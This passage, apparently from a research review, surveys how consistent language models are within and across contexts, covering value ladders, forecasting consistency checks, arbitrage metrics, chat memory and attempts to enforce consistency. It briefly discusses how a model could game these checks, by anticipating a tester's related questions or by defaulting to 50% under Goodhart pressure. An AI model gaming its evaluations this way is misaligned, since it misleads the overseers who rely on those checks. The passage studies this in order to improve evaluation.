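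They then compared every rung with 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, in separate queries, 20 times each. A model that prefers giving a human ten minutes of ordinary happiness to saving one alligator from death should also prefer giving ten minutes of greater happiness to saving the alligator. If it chooses the alligator instead, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers greater happiness to ordinary happiness. On the project's website, *Incoherent Values?* shows GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, failing this comparison. At two of the six steps up the ladder, it chose the human's happiness less often than at the rung below.

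When both options came from the same ladder, models picked the higher rung 97.3% of the time on average. Against a given outside outcome, though, the chance of choosing the ladder option rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5% of cases. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
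| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both columns, and two very small models did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with capability. They speculate that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small ones more coherent.

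The ranking of models is less certain than the existence of the cycles. The models mostly chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials, so the reversals are hard to dismiss as noise. But one extra loss in 20 trials can be enough to fail the test, while a model that ignored the rungs and always chose the alligator would pass because its rate would never fall. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, and its choices barely changed from the bottom to the top. Strong fixed preferences may therefore explain some of its high score.

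The results also don't refute *Utility Engineering*. Larger models could have fewer cycles among a fixed set of outcomes and still fail on finer distinctions, and the GPT-5.4 series includes only three models, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Training after pretraining may matter more than size. The pretrained version of GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1%, although Ajayi and colleagues calculated its score from exact probabilities, so the slightest dip counted as a failure. Subject matter also made a large difference. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on the survival of people and animals, similar to the gap Moore and colleagues found between controversial and uncontroversial topics.

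### Inconsistency as a share of error

A result from January 2026 seems to show some larger models becoming less coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether the failures of advanced AI will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of accidents. They asked models the same question at least 30 times, with different worked examples in front of it, and divided the error into two parts:

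error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and a model whose mistakes are all scatter scores 1.

Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average score is 0.6, so bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The error is their sum, 0.40, and error-incoherence is the share of it that comes from variance, 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. If a larger model gets the question right 80% of the time, its bias² is 0.04, its variance is 0.16 and its error is 0.20, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. The larger model's answers vary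 less, but its error-incoherence is higher because bias² fell by a larger proportion than variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family of open models, up to 32 billion parameters, on a test of general knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough guide to difficulty. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions.

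In the yes-or-no example, a model that is right at rate r has variance r(1 − r) and error 1 − r, so its error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, equals its accuracy, r. On a hard question that small models nearly always get wrong, a larger model that is sometimes right therefore has a higher score. On easy questions, a larger model can have a lower score. Suppose a small model gets each of ten easy questions right 80% of the time, for a score of 0.8 over the whole set. A larger model gets nine of them right every time but makes a systematic error on the tenth, which it gets right only 10% of the time. Its score is 0.09 ÷ 0.90 = 0.1.

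Rising accuracy alone could thus produce both trends. The equality with accuracy doesn't hold for the main measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, because that measure uses probabilities over several options. But Hägele and colleagues report similar results for versions based on squared error and on simple right-or-wrong scoring. Their measure compares only repeated answers to one question, so it doesn't show whether larger models give more or fewer contradictory answers to related questions.

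### How mistakes spread within one answer

Studies of how model size affects coherence within a single context have mostly measured how mistakes spread. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers without extended reasoning, and a version of Claude with web search checked each claim. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose steadily with size, to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Over the same range, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%.

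Multiplying the base rate by the factor gives the rate after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% for the smallest model to about 50% for the largest. The larger model was less likely to fabricate in both situations. The factor grew partly because the base rate fell. No rate can exceed 100%, so a model that starts from 74% can't have a factor above 1.35. Odds have no such ceiling, and by that measure the larger model's fabrications were still more clustered. The odds of an unsupported claim were about 1.4 times as high after a fabrication for the smallest model and 2.4 times as high for the largest.

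On the same prompts, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the one with 32 billion weights. But the larger model deteriorated more over the course of an answer, relative to where it began. Its share of unsupported claims rose from 11% to roughly 28%, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to roughly 72%. The paper's abstract calls bigger models "less reliable", which is true only in this sense.

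Fabrications can cluster even if none causes the next. A small model makes mistakes everywhere, whereas a large one makes them mainly in the obscure parts of a subject, which may come one after another. Chakrabarti compared claims within answers that contained both accurate and fabricated ones, which controls for obscure subjects but not for obscure passages. Chakrabarti got better evidence by intervening between a fabrication and the next claim, making the model less likely to choose words on which its disagreement with a stronger model was unusually large or small. This prevented 21 to 60% of the second fabrications, with bigger effects in larger models. The intervention held the average disagreement fixed, but it used the stronger model to identify the words, so some of that model's knowledge may have helped prevent the fabrications.

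All this measures coherence only indirectly, because the checker compared each claim with the web and never with the other claims. The factor rises equally whether a model invents a brother for a scientist and then a birthplace for that brother, which are consistent, or gives the scientist two different wrong birth years, which conflict. A model that follows its own text more closely should produce more chains of consistent fabrications, which would increase agreement within the context.

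In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) inserted the mistakes themselves, which rules out obscure subjects as an explanation. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, even these models became less accurate. Increasing model size did not reduce this effect and seemed to strengthen it.

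Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and that the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. This self-conditioning doesn't make the model's outputs agree, because a new wrong total doesn't support an old one. A model can therefore become more sensitive to its own earlier output without becoming more coherent.

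### Effects of reasoning

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn more or less independently. Chakrabarti's models did not reason before answering, but many current models do so by default, so neither trend with size necessarily holds for these current models.

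The effect of reasoning on coherence across separate contexts depends on the test. Reasoning raised the value-ladder scores of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's score. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning made models' answers to personality questions vary more between runs, even as it made the models more certain of each answer. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into two halves by how long the model had reasoned. Error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning, although accuracy was about the same.

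These findings are compatible. Reasoning varies from run to run, as Smolin and Wilder found, so it can add noise to answers about personality, where there is little to work out. It can still help a model rank more happiness above less. Any difference in coherence between an older model that answers at once and a newer one that reasons first could therefore come from the reasoning or from other differences between the models.

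### Whether the two forms scale differently

The studies of coherence across contexts and within them used different tasks, models and measures, so they don't support the conclusion that the first improves and the second deteriorates. Those that found improvement across contexts measured agreement on number sequences and output probabilities, in OpenAI models from 2023 and small pretrained models. Those that found deterioration within contexts measured how errors spread, which is not the opposite of agreement. They used long factual answers and running totals, mostly from open models without reasoning.

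Rising accuracy distorts the comparison further. Suppose a model answers questions about a claim and its negation in separate contexts, and is right with probability r each time. The answers clash if exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

2r(1 − r)

At 70% accuracy, 42% of the pairs of answers contradict each other. This falls to 18% at 90% accuracy and 4% at 98%. Higher accuracy alone would cut contradictions to about a tenth of their original rate, even if the model did nothing to make its answers consistent. A study that finds fewer contradictions in better models therefore has to find a larger drop than this to show that the models also became better at keeping their answers consistent.

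Questions without right answers avoid the problem in principle, but results on them are mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models had more coherent preferences, but the value ladders showed no clear trend with size. Size alone also did not help in tests by Tsujimura and colleagues. It is therefore uncertain how much of larger models' improvement in across-context coherence comes from their greater accuracy.

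### Measuring both forms on the same models

No published study seems to have counted contradictions both within and across contexts in a series of increasingly capable models. Filbry and colleagues counted both on the same forecasting scenarios, but they tested only three models, which is too few to show a trend. The next closest studies come from personality testing.

Sandhan and colleagues gave their questionnaire to three sizes of Llama, an open model from Meta, with and without its earlier answers in view. Averaging over the five kinds of change they made between runs gives the share of statements that a model rated identically in all three:

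| Model | Earlier answers hidden | Earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52% | 54% |

Agreement rose with model size when earlier answers were hidden. Seeing those answers helped the mid-sized model a lot, the largest very little, and the smallest not at all. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the smallest model's poor result to a weak ability to learn from examples in the context. The mid-sized model is also the newest of the three, which may have helped it.

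Tosato and colleagues found a similar divide with more models. They gave personality questionnaires to open models of many sizes, up to 250 times each, with the questions in different orders. Larger models gave steadier ratings, though even those with over 400 billion weights had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Including the earlier questions and answers made models with at least 50 billion weights more consistent and smaller ones much less so, though only four models in this comparison were that large. Both studies suggest that a model must reach a certain size before it can use its earlier answers to steady its later ones.

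Both studies compared one run with another, though, so their figures do not include the rate of contradictions inside a conversation.

Research on simulated characters examines both settings more directly, but it measures drift rather than contradiction. The simulated patients in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* were more consistent across conversations than within one. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but observers' ratings of how strongly the most pronounced characters came through fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. Neither study tested whether these patterns change as models become more capable.

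Evidence about the newest models is limited. The most recent models in the studies of scale described here are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the evidence on how mistakes spread only covers models up to 2025. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist reports a subjective impression that the characters of AI assistants are becoming less coherent as the models improve.

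### An experiment that would settle the question

A suitable experiment would use one family of models in at least five sizes, all with the same training, and run each with reasoning turned off and on. The questions could be 200 pairs, each made up of a claim and its negation. Half the claims would be facts that the experimenter can check, and half would be forecasts, whose answers no model could have learned. Each model would face every pair in three ways:

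1. Each question comes in a fresh context, 100 times. This gives the probability p of a yes to the claim and q of a yes to the negation, and p + q − 1 measures the incoherence.
2. Both questions come in one conversation, in both orders, with the first answer visible. The experimenter counts contradictions and checks whether the order changes which side the model takes.
3. The conversation is the same, but a neutral mark replaces the first answer, as in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. The difference from the second version measures self-conditioning.

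The experimenter would need to calculate and subtract the sampling noise, because with 100 answers to each question, even a perfectly coherent model would have an average squared gap of up to 0.005. To control for accuracy, the experimenter would compare models on factual questions that each of them gets right equally often, say 60 to 80% of the time. The larger models would get harder questions, so the forecasts would serve as a check. The first version needs 40,000 short answers per model, about a tenth as many as Ajayi and colleagues collected for their ladders.

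If the gap p + q − 1 shrank as models got larger, at equal accuracy, the weights would be getting more coherent. If the gap stayed the same while contradictions within conversations became rarer, larger models would only be getting better at staying consistent with their first answer.

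## Checking a model with separate queries

A tester may know how the right answers to several questions must fit together without knowing any of the answers. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, the tester can see before the tournament starts that the model has made a mistake.

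Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a general test. A consistency check uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, chosen so that

if P(x1, …, xn) holds for the questions, then Q(y1, …, yn) holds for the correct answers

In the example, x1 is the question about winning the tournament, x2 is the question about the group stage, and Q is the condition that y1 is no higher than y2. If the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can detect this without knowing y1 or y2, but doesn't learn which answer is wrong. A forecast is "wrong" here if it differs from what a coherent forecaster with the same information would give, regardless of how the event turns out. At least one of the model's answers must be wrong in this sense because no coherent set of credences contains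 both.

This argument holds even if the model gives both answers in one conversation, but the check would then miss many mistakes. If its earlier answer of 50% is in the context, the model will probably put the group stage above 50%, even if it would have answered 40% in a fresh context. The check would therefore mostly measure self-conditioning.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

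Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to test models that are better than people at a task, so they tested a chess engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela rates a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The engine ran in a deterministic mode, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance.

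For forecasts, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which reasoned before each answer. They asked each question several times and took the median. The table gives the share of cases with a "strong" violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its negation sum to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
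| Forecasts follow a necessary trend (a world record for the 100 metres cannot get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rates for different rules are not directly comparable. For negation, a score of 0.2 is a gap of 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal, so a gap of only 0.04 gives the same score. Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

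People disagree about who should get bail, but few would say that a longer criminal record should help. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions in which the record was better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied the suspect bail but granted it when the record was made worse. They suggest the model did better here than on forecasts because each case had only a few features, so a simple rule could cover every case.

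### Ten rules and a common measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules. They began with one set of 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another of 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into related questions, and another model call rejected any that did not have the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answered every question in a separate query.

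In the table, f(A) is the forecast for event A. The middle columns show how often o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke each rule. The last two show how strongly violations of each rule correlated with forecasting error across models.

| Rule | Condition | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with error, forecasting sites | Correlation with error, news |
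|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | f(A) = f(A reworded) | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | f(A) ≤ f(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B) + f(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | f(A and B) is at most the smaller of f(A) and f(B), and at least f(A) + f(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
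| Or | f(A or B) is at least the larger of f(A) and f(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | f(A or B) = f(A) + f(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | f(A) × f(B given A) = f(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | f(A) × f(B given A) × f(C given A and B) = f(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | f(A) = f(A given B) × f(B) + f(A given not B) × (1 − f(B)) | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

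To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues needed a common unit, and they chose the profit that a trader could guarantee. Imagine a market that quotes the model's forecasts as prices and lets a trader change them. If the trader moves a price from f to p, the market pays log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. A negative payment is a loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the trader can be sure of making whatever happens. For the negation rule it is

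V = −2 log( √(f(A) × (1 − f(not A))) + √((1 − f(A)) × f(not A)) )

Suppose a model gives 60% to a claim and, in a separate query, 60% to its negation. The trader's best move is to bring both prices down to 50%. One of the two must turn out true, and the trader loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on it. The other must turn out false, and the trader gains log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on that. The profit is 0.041 either way, and the formula gives the same figure:

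V = −2 log(2 × √0.24) = 0.041

Paleka and colleagues count a violation once V reaches 0.01, roughly its value for forecasts of 50% and 60%. V is four times that threshold for the 60/60 model, and 0.079 for Gemini's forecasts of 35% and 88% for the Taiwan blockade.

Now suppose the model can see its first forecast when it answers the second question. It subtracts and says 40%:

V = −2 log(√0.36 + √0.16) = −2 log 1 = 0

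The violation has disappeared, although the model would still give the negation 60% in a fresh context. Even a partial adjustment hides most of the violation, because V grows roughly with the square of the gap. If the model moves only halfway, to 50%, V falls to 0.010.

The metric also gives a gap more weight when the forecasts are close to 0 or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, as do forecasts of 50% and 60%, but V is 0.057 for the first pair and 0.010 for the second. This seems reasonable, since the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance of the other event, which is eleven times the 1% forecast.

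The threshold allows for some noise, but it isn't adjusted to how noisy the particular model is. Paleka and colleagues also used a second metric, which compares each gap with the variation expected from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and counts outcomes. They chose 400 themselves and left estimating the variation in a real model's forecasts to later work. Some of o1-mini's failures are therefore probably sampling noise. This matters most for the paraphrase rule, where two runs of the same prompt could also have differed by ten points.

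### Fourteen questions, asked separately or together

Each of Paleka and colleagues' rules covers two to four forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked a larger set together and used newer models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "any rise" or "anything but a large fall". They asked each question in a separate session.

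A program then looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when a set of credences is incoherent. In one case, the forecasts were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other. The first two should add up to the third, but they sum to only 78.33%. At prices matching the forecasts, a trader could buy a bet paying a third of a dollar on each of the first two and sell one on the last, for a certain profit of 1.1 cents.

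The profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. To make them coherent, at least one must move by that many points, and none needs to move further. Here, raising the first two and lowering the third by 1.1 points each would be enough.

Across 100 cases, the average was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. An average of 0.2 points is too small to matter to most users, but it is more than rounding could produce. Noise contributes little to it, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions.

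In other versions of the test, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent when some of the questions linked two stocks or several days, or when the prompt included a personal remark, even one about having had coffee that morning. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. The two most harmful remarks were an expression of optimism about the stock and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut-feeling remark accompanied every question, so a model that moved toward 70% each time would have raised its forecasts for both an event and its opposite.

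Andrews and Sarkar also put all 14 questions into a single query, which reduced the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B almost to the level of rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events without such a simple relation increased it. The improvement therefore depends on including questions that constrain one another, not just on including more questions.

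This experiment doesn't isolate self-conditioning, because the combined query shows the model all the questions as well as the answers it has already written. The model could have worked out a single set of probabilities first and then derived all 14 answers from it. Andrews and Sarkar take the result as a sign that models can be more coherent when something prompts them to think about related events. Under either explanation, a tester who used only the combined query would have missed nearly all the incoherence that the separate queries found. Andrews and Sarkar ran this comparison on only one model, which was already the most coherent of the 15.

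A high consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester asked the questions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on checks for mutually exclusive outcomes and for outcomes that imply each other. These scores would be comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues only if each probability came from a separate query.

### Saved memory between conversations

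Opening a new chat doesn't guarantee a fresh context, because many assistants now save information from one conversation and use it in later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, in which the software puts a list of statements about the user at the top of each new conversation. The conversations then share that list as well as the model's weights.

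If memory contains the model's earlier answer, the two questions in a consistency check are no longer separate, and the model can subtract 60 from 100 as it would in a single conversation. If memory contains only facts about the user, the model can't copy its answer, but those facts still influence both forecasts. A note that the user expects a blockade of Taiwan might raise the forecast for a blockade and lower the forecast for its negation. The two forecasts would then be coherent but different from those the model would give someone else. The note might also raise both forecasts, as the remark about 70% could have done.

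How chat memory works depends on the product and changes often. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison reported that ChatGPT's memory carried over the user's messages but not the assistant's replies, so the model's earlier forecast would reach a new chat only if the user had repeated it. He reported that Claude, at the time, started each conversation blank and searched the full text of past chats when the user asked it to.

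Pulipaka and colleagues tested how memory affects the answers of 18 models. When some of the stored facts had nothing to do with the question, they affected the median model's answers anyway in 53% of cases. When the question called for an objective answer whatever the user believed, the median model deferred to the user's beliefs in 97% of cases. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. But they show that a few lines of stored text can change an answer in a new conversation.

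Researchers can avoid the problem by using a developer interface, where they control what goes into the context, but in a consumer app they need to choose the settings carefully. Anthropic explains that a user can turn memory off for one chat, but Claude may still find that chat later when it searches past conversations. If a tester turned memory off only for the first question, Claude could still find its first answer during the second conversation. Claude does not retrieve information from "incognito" chats this way, and Anthropic notes that any search of past chats appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the tester can see that it happened.

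### Consistency as evidence of accuracy

A failed check shows incoherence only if the tester is right about how the questions are related. The value of a passed check depends on whether consistent models also tend to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested for this link on questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes.

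Violations of the conditional rule predicted forecasting error best, with a correlation of 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. Violations of the and-or rule were almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.02. The correlation for negation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Combining all ten rules gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49.

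The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 (ten rules, two sets of questions and two metrics), each calculated on no more than 15 forecasters, so it probably overstates how well the rule would do on new models. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. They also found that a general knowledge exam predicted forecasting error with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, not far below those of the ten rules combined.

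Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relation between coherence and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 between their 15 models' rankings on the two measures. But the accuracy scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some of the newer models may have seen the actual stock returns in training, which could improve both coherence and accuracy.

Consistency may not show whether a particular answer is right, even if it is a good guide to which model is better. C3 and similar scores identify wrong answers because wrong answers tend to vary, but some wrong answers stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models factual questions and looked for errors that were the same in all 15 random samples and in the answer at temperature 0. As models grew from 3 to 72 billion weights in one family and from 1 to 70 billion in another, errors that varied became much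 rarer. Errors that repeated stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes.

A standard detector that measures how much the samples vary distinguished varying errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For repeated errors, it scored 0.36 to 0.54, where chance is 0.5. This poor result was nearly guaranteed, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors because they didn't vary. The more useful findings are how common repeated errors are and that different models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong, so comparing two models may reveal errors that repeating the question to one of them does not.

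Related questions can also catch errors that repetition misses. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself about two films by changing the release date of one to suit the question. If the model had always placed that film in the same wrong year, no question about release dates would have produced a contradiction.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, mainly because false answers can agree with each other. They do so when they come from the same false premise or belong to a well-constructed false story. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are perfectly coherent, and no Dutch book exists against them. A model that can guess which related questions a tester would ask could also make its answers agree without a shared context.

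A model may also pass because the tester didn't try the queries it fails on. With Leela, a search for bad positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact of the case rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" decisions.

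Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. They tested consistency by asking ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something that met a condition, such as a multiple-choice question whose right answer was "none of the above". In a second call, the same model had to answer that question or judge its own work. The link between consistency and medical mistakes remained after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam.

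The comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The relation also weakened a lot when Mancoridis and Hitzig dropped one of their 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer for an incomplete reason and then judges it. The second call included the output of the first, so a model that approves of most things would look consistent. They say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real agreement. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Andrews and Sarkar's, whose models never saw their earlier answers. It is a reason for caution about letting a model review its own work, as many automated systems do.

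### Enforcing the rules

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate too. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it

1. writes related questions that a chosen rule connects to the original;
2. asks the underlying model each of them separately;
3. finds the coherent forecasts that the trader in the arbitrage metric would move the prices to;
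4. returns the adjusted forecast for the original question.

For negation, this means averaging the log odds of the model's forecast for the claim with the log odds implied by its forecast for the negation. The model's weights don't change, and no context contains both answers.

The program's answers can still violate the rule it enforces. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program averages the first two and returns about 55% for the original question. For the first paraphrase, it averages the last two and returns about 65%. Applying the program to its own output narrows the gap, but the cost rises steeply. With all ten rules, one round takes 49 model calls per question and costs about two cents. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

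Paleka and colleagues therefore enforced only a few of the rules, using GPT-4o mini. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds:

| Rule enforced | Failures of that rule, before and after | Average violation of the conditional rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
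| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation nearly eliminated violations of that rule, but it more than doubled the average violation of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Failures of the "and" rule rose from 20% to 65%. Enforcing expected evidence was the least effective at reducing its own rule's failure rate, yet it improved the average over all ten rules and slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing a rule does not reliably improve either accuracy or consistency with other rules.

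Repairing a violation of one coherence rule can break another. Suppose a model gives 30% to event A and 70% to its negation, which is coherent. It gives 15% to "both A and B", but the awkward wording of "not both A and B" leads it to answer 40% instead of 85%. Enforcing the negation rule combines the good forecast of 15% with the 60% implied by the bad one, and returns 34% for "both A and B". This is incoherent because "both A and B" can't be more likely than A alone, which has a 30% forecast. The original forecasts broke only the negation rule, and the repair caused the new violation by changing a forecast that was fine.

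Fluri and colleagues had earlier tried to improve consistency with a prompt that told the model to write out the opposite question first and then answer both. GPT-4's strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase comes from only five more failures, so this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign that the benefit spread to the other rules.

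A forecaster can also pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. Rewarding a model for passing these checks can push it toward 50%, or toward any other pattern that the checks can't distinguish from knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn that consistency could be subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The correlations with accuracy come from models that weren't trained to pass these particular checks, and they may not hold for models that were (see "Label-free training and debate: which answers can see each other").

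Where outcomes are available, rewarding accuracy seems to be a safer way to improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on about 50,000 questions from past news, rewarding it for accurate and well-calibrated forecasts but not for consistency. The model's overall consistency on Paleka and colleagues' long-range questions improved, though not on every rule. Developers can't reward accuracy on questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a second model could keep generating new checks that it predicts the first will fail, so that the first can't overfit to a fixed list.

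## Label-free training and debate: which answers can see each other

When nobody knows the right answers, developers can't reward a model for accuracy, but they can reward agreement among its answers. Some methods build this agreement into the training data or the weights, while debate relies on a judge to notice when a debater's claims conflict. In each case, the value of the agreement depends on whether one answer was in the model's context when it produced the next.

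### Contrast-consistent search

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true, even when the model's written answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true.

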